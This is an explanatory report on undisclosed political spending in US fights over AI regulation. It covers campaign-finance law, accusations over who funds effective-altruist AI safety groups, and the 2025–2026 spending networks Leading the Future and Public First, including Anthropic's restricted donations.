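# Dark money and undisclosed political spending in US fights over AI policy

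## Before the AI fights: how US law lets political donors stay unnamed

Dark money is spending to influence elections or policy whose original donors the public cannot identify. The Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, first used the term during the 2010 midterm elections. In the 2020 federal elections, groups that did not disclose their donors spent more than $1 billion. Conservative groups accounted for about 86 percent of such spending in 2012, but in 2020 about $514 million of it helped Democrats and $200 million helped Republicans. In the 2026 midterms, two networks of political groups, Leading the Future and Public First, spent on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, and critics of each called its money dark.

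In the strict sense, dark money is political money whose donors are hidden from the public. People also use the phrase loosely for spending with hidden payees or hidden sponsors. A group can name every donor and still hide whom it pays, for instance by paying a shell company that then hires others, which is the subject of a 2026 complaint about Delaware companies. A sponsor is hidden when the audience doesn't know who is behind a message, as when an influencer reads out a paid script and presents it as a personal opinion.

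### Citizens United, SpeechNow and the super PAC

In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in Citizens United v. FEC that corporations and unions may spend without limit on independent expenditures, which are ads that openly urge a vote for or against a federal candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign. (The FEC, or Federal Election Commission, collects campaign-finance reports and enforces campaign-finance law.) The Court reasoned that the government may restrict political money only to prevent corruption, and that spending independent of a candidate does not corrupt the candidate.

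That ruling covered spending, and a case that had begun more than two years earlier extended it to donations. In November 2007 SpeechNow, a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for such ads, asked the FEC whether it would have to register as a political committee. According to the FEC's summary of the case, the agency's lawyers drafted an answer saying that it would, and that contribution limits would apply, but the commission had only two of the four members it needed to issue one. So SpeechNow sued. A district court sided with the FEC, partly because it feared that wealthy donors would hide behind groups with "dubious and misleading names". On 26 March 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed that ruling on contribution limits. It held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else, and it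 struck down the $5,000 limit on such gifts. It upheld the duty to register and report.

The two rulings led to the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate with them. According to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, such a committee must register within 10 days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a year. It must then report the name, address, occupation and employer of everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, and list every payee above the same amount. It must also report large ad purchases within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before an election.

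Super PACs are fairly transparent, with one large gap. The donor named in a super PAC's report can be an organisation, and the original source of the money "is not necessarily disclosed", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. The list of payees has a similar gap, since it names the firms the super PAC paid but usually not the people those firms paid in turn.

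### The social welfare nonprofit

Political donors who stay unnamed usually give through a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. Unlike a 501(c)(3) charity, which may lobby only a little and may not campaign at all, a 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit. It may also campaign, provided that campaigning is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025).

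The statute requires 501(c)(4) groups to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, but Treasury regulations interpret "exclusively" as "primarily". The law firm Steptoe, in *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s*, notes that neither the Treasury nor the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has ever attached a number to that word. The familiar 49 percent limit is a lawyers' rule of thumb based on reading "primarily" as "more than half", which would let a group put just under half of its spending into elections. The Campaign Legal Center, which litigates for stricter rules, blames the IRS for this reading in *Demanding Disclosure from Dark Money Nonprofits (Freedom Path v. IRS)*. More cautious advisers suggest 40 or even 30 percent. There is also no settled way to measure campaign activity, a complaint that the Congressional Research Service records in *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity*.

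The legal arrangement that lets donors stay unnamed may not last. On 30 September 2025, a federal district court ruled in the case of Freedom Path, an advocacy group that applied for 501(c)(4) status in 2011 and was finally refused in 2020. Thomson Reuters reported that the decision "creates significant uncertainty" for all such groups. *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules* (Tuck, Dickerson and Reid, 2025) compares the decision with a ruling from about a year earlier and finds the two in tension: the IRS rules may be too vague to be constitutional, while the courts are defining social welfare more narrowly than the IRS did.

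Issue ads let a 501(c)(4) do a great deal without coming near the limit. An issue ad may praise or attack a politician but does not tell viewers how to vote. The distinction comes from Buckley v. Valeo (1976), in which the Supreme Court confined parts of election law to messages with express words such as "vote for" or "defeat". An ad that says "Vote against Senator Smith" is an independent expenditure, while one that says "Senator Smith voted against protecting children online; call and complain" is an issue ad, even in October of an election year. The IRS separately considers whether an ad names a candidate, runs close to an election and targets the voters in that race. The same ad can therefore be an issue ad under election law and campaign activity under tax law.

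An electioneering communication is a television or radio ad that names a federal candidate and reaches that candidate's voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Anyone who spends more than $10,000 a year on these ads must report to the FEC by the end of the next day, according to the FEC's *Other filers*. The definition excludes ads that run only online.

Otherwise the public record of a 501(c)(4) is mostly its annual tax return, Form 990. The form lists the group's income and spending, its officers and their pay, its best-paid contractors and its grants to other organisations, and it includes a schedule of political activity. Schedule B covers large contributions, but for a 501(c)(4) it gives the amounts without the donors' names. Chung (2023), in testimony to a House committee, explained that these groups need not give donors' names even to the IRS. Inside Political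 Law traces this change to a Treasury rule of 28 May 2020.

The return also isn't due until four and a half months after the group's financial year ends, and any group can get six more months by requesting an extension. A group whose financial year is the calendar year can therefore wait until mid-November 2027 to report its spending on the November 2026 midterms.

### When a nonprofit must name its donors

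Federal election law, at 52 U.S.C. 30104(c), requires a group that is not a political committee but spends more than $250 a year on independent expenditures to report them and identify contributors who gave more than $200. But for decades an FEC regulation limited this to contributors who gave for the specific ad in the report. Because donors rarely give that way, groups named almost no one.

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, challenged the practice in 2012 with a complaint against Crossroads GPS, a conservative 501(c)(4) that had bought ads in Senate races. The FEC commissioners split 3–3, one vote short of opening an investigation. CREW went to court and won in 2018. The D.C. Circuit affirmed the decision in August 2020, finding that the regulation conflicted with the statute "twice over". According to the FEC's summary of CREW v. FEC, the statute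 requires a group to name everyone who gave it more than $200 in a year to influence elections, and to identify which of them meant to pay for independent expenditures.

Donors could still stay anonymous after that. The FEC deleted the old regulation in 2022 and replaced it with only a note that the statute still applies, according to the agency's *Commission adopts interim final rule on independent expenditure reporting* (2022). Under guidance on the FEC's website, groups are to name people whose gifts they received "earmarked for political purposes". Three of the six commissioners then announced that they would count a gift as earmarked only if the donor designated it for express advocacy or gave in response to a request for express advocacy money, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Commissioners Issue New Guidance on Donor Disclosure* (2022). Under their reading, an unrestricted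 gift stays off the report even if the group later spends all of it on ads that say "vote against". Three commissioners cannot make law, but they can block enforcement because it takes four votes.

The law firm TRSG (2020) advised clients that the duty to disclose donors appears to cover only money that arrives in the same quarter as the ad, so a donor who gives in an earlier quarter can stay unnamed. Section 30104(c) also does not apply when a nonprofit gives its money to a super PAC, because the nonprofit buys no ads itself.

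### Two bans

Federal contractors may not contribute to candidates, parties or political committees, including super PACs, from the start of contract negotiations until the work is complete. Several of the largest AI companies sell to the government. In 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The ban applies to the company that holds the contract. Its executives and employees may give their own money, and the company may still fund lobbying and issue ads by a 501(c)(4). Penalties have been modest. Suffolk Construction, a contractor, paid a $34,000 fine in 2017 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC.

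Federal law also forbids giving in another person's name. A donor may not give money to a friend, a shell company or a nonprofit with instructions to pass it to a super PAC under the intermediary's name. In a 2017 settlement, the FEC collected $350,000 over a $1.71 million gift that had reached a super PAC under the name of the American Conservative Union, a nonprofit. An ordinary pass-through donation is lawful because the donor officially lets the nonprofit decide what to do with the money, though outsiders can seldom check whether it did.

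### One gift by three routes

Suppose that an investor wants to spend $10 million on the midterms of 3 November 2026, and writes the cheque on 1 September.

If the investor gives the $10 million directly to a super PAC that files quarterly, the gift appears in the report due on 15 October. Any voter can then look up the investor's name, employer and donation nearly three weeks before the election. The super PAC also reports its larger ad purchases within a day or two. But the investor can avoid being named before the vote by waiting until 15 October to give, because the last pre-election report covers only money received up to 14 October. The name then appears on 3 December, a month after the election.

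If the investor gives $10 million to a 501(c)(4) with no instructions, and the nonprofit then gives $10 million to the super PAC, the super PAC's 15 October report names only the nonprofit, often a bland name, as the donor. The nonprofit files its Form 990 between May and November 2027. That form lists the grant to the super PAC and, on Schedule B, a $10 million contribution, but doesn't name the investor. Discussions of dark money tend to skip a limit on this route. The grant counts as campaign activity, so under the 49 percent reading the nonprofit also needs about $10.4 million of non-campaign spending. If the investor's $10 million were its only money, it could pass on only $4.9 million.

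If the nonprofit keeps the money and buys issue ads, a voter may learn nothing from the FEC. The nonprofit doesn't have to report online ads. It must report television ads that run after 4 September and name a candidate, but the report lists the nonprofit, and lists the investor only if the investor gave for the purpose of funding such ads. A voter could also check the files that television stations must keep on political advertising, but would again find the nonprofit's name. The nonprofit's Form 990 of 2027 gives the totals. As on the previous route, the investor stays anonymous unless someone reveals the name or a journalist uncovers it, as The New York Times did with Barre Seid, a businessman who in 2021 gave stock worth $1.6 billion to a conservative 501(c)(4).

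### A regulator without a quorum

For most of the period in which AI money entered politics, nobody could enforce these rules in civil proceedings. The FEC has six seats and needs four votes for almost any substantive action. One commissioner resigned in January 2025, President Trump removed another at the end of that month (she disputes that he had the power to), and a third left on 30 April, leaving three (Garrett 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). Another resigned in October 2025, leaving two, both Democrats.

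Without four members, the commission cannot open investigations, approve penalties, make rules or issue advisory opinions. It also cannot properly defend itself in court. In April 2026, the FEC notified a judge that it lacked authority to litigate the merits of a case. Staff still receive and publish reports, so super PACs continued to disclose as usual. The law stayed in force, and the Justice Department could still prosecute crimes. Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the backlog had grown to more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees on the evening of 7 December 2026, five weeks after the midterms. Even a full commission often deadlocks, as it did over Crossroads GPS.

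### Privacy against disclosure

The legal case for donor privacy starts with the civil rights movement. Alabama demanded the membership lists of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, and in NAACP v. Alabama (1958) the Supreme Court unanimously refused to allow it. Members whose names had previously become public had lost jobs and faced violence, and the justices reasoned that people who expect such treatment will stop joining. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Court extended this protection to charities whose donors had nothing to fear. California had required charities to give the state the names of their major donors in confidence, then mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of the forms online. The Court struck down the requirement for every charity by a vote of 6–3. The majority found that California rarely used the lists and could have asked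 for them when needed.

The case for disclosure rests on Citizens United, the decision that reformers most dislike. Eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules in front of them, because voters who know who is paying for a message can judge how far to trust it. The Court left an exception for groups that can show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals.

For gifts as large as the investor's $10 million, the disclosure side has the stronger argument. Bonta was about supervising charities, and California never argued that its donor lists informed voters. The exception in Citizens United already covers a group in the NAACP's position. Privacy advocates can fairly answer that large donors do attract harassment, and that a donor's name helps voters judge the motive behind an ad but not whether the ad is true. But motive is much of what voters want to know about an ad from a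 group with a bland name.

Congress could resolve most of this by law. The DISCLOSE Act would make organisations that spend more than $10,000 on elections name their large donors, and would trace money passed through intermediaries back to its source. A version passed the House in 2010 but failed in the Senate. In 2022 the Senate split 49–49 on whether to take up the bill, which needed 60 votes to proceed. No Republican voted in favour. In its December 2026 statement *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, the reform group Issue One was still asking Congress to make political advertisers name their donors before Election Day.

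### Fairshake

The AI donors of 2025 and 2026 had a recent model in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC in the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised more than $200 million, mostly from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It disclosed all three in its FEC reports, so by the strict definition it was hardly dark money. It worked through two affiliates, one for Democratic candidates and one for Republicans, so that the industry would have allies whichever party won. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and both lost.

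Fairshake's ads seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. They covered whatever issues were likely to move voters in each state, and few viewers could have connected the committee named in the ads to an industry. Anyone could find the donors on the FEC's website, but viewers had little reason to search. Politicians knew who was paying, and Fairshake kept a large reserve to remind them that it could spend again in the next election. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake strategist, helped launch Leading the Future on the same plan, with a super PAC, an affiliate for each party and a 501(c)(4).

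## 2023 to 2025: accusations over who pays for AI safety advocacy

Accusations of hidden money in AI politics began about two years before Leading the Future. They targeted effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and above all its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their fortune. Several of the movement's donors believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and they fund research and advocacy to prevent it. Critics say that these donors hid their money, bought influence over policy, and manufactured the public's worry about AI, and the evidence varies greatly from claim to claim.

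### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows whom a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, had placed in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the story for Fortune. The three senators leading AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term dangers and away from rules that would bind AI companies sooner.

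The funder had disclosed much of the influence that Lazzaro called covert. Open Philanthropy posted a grant of $2,869,940 in January 2022 for that year's technology policy fellows and listed the fellows by name beside their host organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, a public call for the next year's applicants, named congressional offices as possible hosts. Anyone who looked could learn who was paying, though few people who met a Senate aide would have thought to check a foundation's website.

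Disclosure doesn't answer the main ethical objection. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon replied that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a conservative magazine. Levine's denial of control doesn't answer Stretton's objection, because a funder doesn't need to pick the fellows if the programme mostly attracts people who already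 share its concerns.

The practice is legal and decades old. The money counts as neither election spending nor lobbying, even though a fellow who helps draft a bill is more directly involved in writing law than most lobbyists are. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. In December 2023, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay, through that association, for AI fellows in Senate offices. Stretton's objection applies at least as strongly to those companies, since they stand to profit from the rules.

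### Weiss-Blatt's map of the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, wrote in Techdirt in December 2023 that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on "existential risk" from AI since 2014. She added up grants listed on the organisations' own websites and in two public databases of donations. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest mainly from three smaller funds, including one set up by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the since-convicted Sam Bankman-Fried. She left out grants for work on nearer-term problems such as privacy, jobs and disinformation.

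Weiss-Blatt could draw this map because the donors had published their grants. A handful of people paid for most of the field, so the funding was concentrated, but it was not dark money because the public could find out who they were.

Techdirt's *2024* put her total at $1.6 billion by the end of that year, though press accounts often give it as "more than $1 billion". Most of the increase came from a change in what she counted. About $665 million of the total was a single gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. She counted the amount the institute received, whether or not it had spent the money. Another $780 million or so came from Open Philanthropy, under headings that include "Global Catastrophic Risks", a category broad enough to cover pandemics.

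The cryptocurrency gift also shows how wrong such a count can be. In 2023 Weiss-Blatt wrote that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90 percent of the institute's funds. Once she included the gift, nearly all of the money had come from other sources. Her critics can't treat public grant data as complete either, because her first count left out the largest donation in the field.

Both totals include technical research, university work and training, so neither measures spending on advocacy alone. Weiss-Blatt's notes list some money for reaching the public, including $7.5 million for the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million for another, Rational Animations. Together, those grants make up less than 1 percent of the $1.6 billion. Other recipients also campaign, so the share spent on persuasion is higher, but the total doesn't show by how much.

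### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited Weiss-Blatt's research and blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks said "propaganda money" had worked, and pointed to a survey in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

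Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and poses unprecedented risks, and said leaders of both parties share this view. A college student who writes about effective altruism told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He added that people shouldn't dismiss a risk just because some rich people believe in it.

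Sacks based his accusation on published grants and offered no evidence of hidden donors. Most of the money went to research and charitable work, and some to policy advocacy, but it was not election money. His accusation depends on his claim about the money's effect.

Weiss-Blatt's own research suggests that the donors and their grantees believe what they say. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* collects old forum posts in which members of the movement advised one another to emphasize malaria nets in public and keep quiet about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2013 that he valued the movement's other causes only for bringing people into "the actual plot". Someone who joined to fight malaria has reason to feel misled. But people who played down a fear of AI in 2013 presumably held it, because at the time it could only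 embarrass them.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

The question of who funds AI safety groups had reached the courts a month before Sacks's post. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a for-profit company, and Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the change. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company demanded communications about Musk, but also about SB 53, a California AI transparency bill that Encode had backed. OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least six other nonprofits that had criticised it.

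Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. He said Encode's entry into the case raised questions about who was funding it and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode. Encode sent OpenAI a formal objection instead of the documents, and by Calvin's account OpenAI never answered it. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, also denied taking Musk's money and objected that OpenAI had asked for records of his contacts with journalists and congressional offices. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not look good. OpenAI did not at the time produce evidence that Musk had paid either group.

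Kwon's question was fair in its narrow form, because federal appeals courts require outsiders who file briefs to state whether a party to the case paid for them. A demand for messages about a state bill goes much further, and the nonprofits' lobbying for that bill was lawful whoever funded it. The episode also gives advocates of donor privacy a better example than most, because a large company was asking for the names of donors to groups that had criticised it.

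### The "$43 Billion Machine"

The accusations and the sums they cited grew in 2026. In late April, the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, published a report on effective altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic, the AI company that most openly supports regulation. The report's summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, describes a network that had spent $5.9 billion, pledged another $37.8 billion and made more than $611 million in political donations, 99.8 percent of them to Democrats.

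More than four-fifths of the $43 billion has therefore not been spent. That portion includes promises by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and how much of that will go to politics is unknown. The other $5.9 billion has been spent, but on far more than AI. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion across all its causes since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and about half of the $2 billion it expects to give in 2026 is for global health charities. GiveWell, which recommends those charities, confirmed the commitment in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Yet in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, the group's president, Buzzetti, described all the money already spent as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes".

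The 99.8 percent figure also means different things in different documents. In the summary it covers all $611 million, but in Buzzetti's announcement it covers only donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The summary's version is hard to believe, because it counts Bankman-Fried among the donors, and he said in a 2022 interview that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats and had kept the Republican gifts dark. If he was telling the truth, the clearest dark money in this story went to the party that Bull Moose says the network opposes. The summary also includes Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, although he has written a book in praise of AI and doesn't fit the label "doomer" well.

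Bull Moose's report still has a point about partisanship. By its count, Moskovitz has given $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans. Donations of that kind are election spending, but they are also public, so Bull Moose could add them up.

Bull Moose is less open about its own funding. It is a 501(c)(4), according to Wikipedia's *Bull Moose Project*, so it does not have to name its donors. Its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* credits its expansion to unnamed "supporters". Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* says that the group shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, a hub for Trump allies. CREW's *Anonymous donations provide big payday for Trump-allied election deniers' group* found that four anonymous donors supplied more than 62 percent of the institute's $36.3 million revenue in 2022. None of this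 shows that AI companies paid for the report, and Bull Moose has also supported an antitrust bill aimed at the largest technology platforms, which would be unusual for an industry front. But its funding fits the strict definition of dark money better than Coefficient Giving's published grants do.

### Humans First

In 2026, the newsletter The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* made a different accusation, that Humans First, which presents itself as a nonpartisan movement of ordinary people, was a front built to win over conservatives. Sacks promoted the charge on X. The evidence was that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, had incorporated the group without advertising their day jobs and had set up a lobbying organisation two months later. The center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving.

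If the account of the founders is right, the complaint is about a hidden sponsor, and supporters had good reason to want to know. The $12 million is weaker evidence, because it went to the center and the article identifies no donor to Humans First. The article also doesn't support its claim that the group's real aim is censorship. It concedes that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two prominent conservatives who share the group's worries, may be sincere, and that the organisers "didn't build these views". The Dossier is also a partisan publication, and the article does not discuss who pays for it.

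On the industry's side, Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, claims more than 500,000 supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* reports that most of them appear to have signed up through online ads, which cost the group $500,000 or more. (Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes money from AI safety donors.) Paid recruitment doesn't prove that the supporters of either Build American AI or Humans First are insincere.

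By September the main target was Anthropic. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) traced groups that warn about AI to the company's allies, while *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort to make its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of "doomerism". Two months later *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) attacked the movement from the opposite side, for being too close to AI companies. Williams has the better case because, as TNW points out, much of the next wave of safety money will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that the recipients are supposed to scrutinise. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, insists that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and its money so far has come overwhelmingly from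 Facebook stock.

### Did the money manufacture public concern?

Polls give little support to Sacks's claim. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, before ChatGPT existed, 37 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was 38 percent in December 2022, jumped to 52 percent by August 2023 and stayed at about half through 2025. The jump followed both ChatGPT's release and the widely covered open letters on extinction risk, so the timing doesn't rule out some effect from advocacy. But safety donors kept spending after 2023, and concern did not keep rising with their budgets.

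The Ipsos survey that Sacks cited has a similar problem. Canadians and the Dutch were about as sceptical of AI as Americans, and Americans had become slightly more positive about it since 2022, during the supposed propaganda campaign.

Support for regulation is broad. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans, including large majorities in both parties, wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) says voters favour letting states pass their own AI laws by two to one, but it is an advocacy group that opposes the AI industry's super PACs, so its figure deserves less weight. In May 2026 Fortune reported that much of Trump's movement favoured AI regulation.

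For most of the past decade, the donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions rather than the general public, and they turned to social media videos only recently, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ControlAI, one of the groups now paying online creators, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A post in Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, listed by Reletter, says the extinction warnings failed to resonate with the public, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's use of her work.

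The donors' influence on officials is much more plausible. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, posting as lukeprog, credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included export controls on chips and Europe's draft code of practice for AI. The Horizon fellowship is also work of this kind. A few donors probably had a strong influence on which AI dangers Washington took seriously, and they exerted it mostly through grants that anyone could look up.

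## August 2025 to July 2026: two spending networks and what each disclosed

Until 2025, AI safety donors had paid mostly for research, fellowships and advocacy. People in the AI industry began to organise election spending in August 2025, and the safety camp followed three months later. Each side built a network of super PACs with a nonprofit that keeps its donors' names private. In the industry network, the super PAC Leading the Future gives money to its nonprofit. In the safety network, money moves in the other direction, from the nonprofit Public First Action to its super PACs. As a result, voters could find out who supplied nearly all of the industry network's super PAC money, but less than a fifth of the safety network's.

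### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started with a promise of $100 million. According to Fortune (2025), its main backers were Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz, and it planned to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties. The group wants a single set of light federal rules that would override stricter state laws. It leaves most of the advertising to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. It sent each of them $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that it sent each another $10 million in the second quarter.

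The first filing by the super PAC Leading the Future, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), shows $50.1 million in contributions from August to December 2025. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million, Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, and a company called Perplex AI gave $100,000.

The filing also lists $12.5 million each for Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders, but these entries repeat the firm's $25 million. When a partnership gives to a political committee, the rules attribute the gift to both the firm and its partners, so the treasurer enters the full amount under the firm's name and then each partner's share, labeled "partnership attribution". The shares don't count toward total contributions, which would otherwise come to $75.1 million.

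The founders are listed again in February 2026, at $12.5 million each. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) for the first quarter shows total receipts of $25.2 million, so the firm can't have given another $25 million that quarter. The $25 million that press accounts credit to each founder is therefore half of the firm's $50 million, not additional money.

Some reporters have added the firm's and its founders' contributions together, which counts the same $50 million twice. Koltai (2026) wrote in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation, that FEC filings show $125 million from the Brockmans, the firm and its founders. That total combines $25 million from the Brockmans, $50 million from the firm and $25 million from each of the two founders. The correct figure is $75 million. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), a page of its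 campaign finance tracker, avoids the error by listing the founders and leaving out the firm.

Transfers inside the network can cause the same problem. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives the network's combined fundraising as $80.8 million, about $5 million more than outside donors gave, apparently because it counts the first transfer to Think Big as new money. The only sizeable outside gift to Think Big was $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway.

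The double count is easy to miss because Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025. In April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million, including its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Its filings through the end of March show $75.5 million, including interest.

An unfulfilled pledge may explain part of the gap. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but they never gave the second half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff in June that he felt "terrible" about the distraction the super PAC had become and had no plans to give more. The rest could be other pledges or money that went to the network's nonprofit, but outsiders can't tell which.

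### Build American AI and Innovation Council Action

That nonprofit is Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that Leading the Future set up in October 2025 to run issue ads for federal AI rules. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. Build American AI does not name its donors.

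Leading the Future gave Build American AI $500,000 in October 2025, according to the filing, though NOTUS reported $5 million. In the first quarter of 2026, the super PAC spent about $350,000 on everything except transfers to other political committees, so it can't have made another large grant then. If Build American AI spent what it planned, more than $9 million of the money came from donors whose names are not public. That is dark money in the strict sense, although it paid for issue ads.

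In March 2026 a third group, Innovation Council Action, said it would spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda. It is also a 501(c)(4), and its donors are as hidden as Build American AI's. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs it, and David Sacks welcomed it. The White House had reportedly been unhappy that Leading the Future also supported Democrats. In June, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group in federal records and no ads on Google or Meta. A video the group had posted on YouTube had 15 views. A spokesperson replied that earlier reports of its spending and structure were still accurate.

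### Public First

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, launched Public First in November 2025 in response to Leading the Future. They planned to spend $50 million to $100 million on the midterms, according to danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. The network's central nonprofit, a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action, funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and a bipartisan one also called Public First.

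Most of the super PACs' money passes through the nonprofit Public First Action, so their reports list it as the contributor. A few donors give directly to the super PACs under their own names. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action was so far the only AI-related 501(c)(4) putting money into super PACs.

### Anthropic's restricted gifts

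On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote about public education and policy, but also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. The announcement mentioned no limit on how Public First Action could use the money.

Journalists at Bloomberg, The Washington Post and Transformer assumed in their articles that Anthropic's gift to the nonprofit was funding super PACs. Futurism's *Influencer Era* described Public First Action as a group "backed solely by Anthropic" that would boost candidates. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected these reports.

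In April Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Anthropic answered that it had restricted the donation from "being used to influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The company's statement gave no reason, though the contractor ban would explain the restriction. Transformer argued that two months of ambiguity had probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and other donors thought one of the richest AI companies was backing its election campaign. With the restriction, the group was less of a match for Leading the Future than it had seemed.

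Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July, and this time the restriction appeared in the announcement's first paragraph. It applied to both gifts and covered federal, state and local races, which is broader than the April wording.

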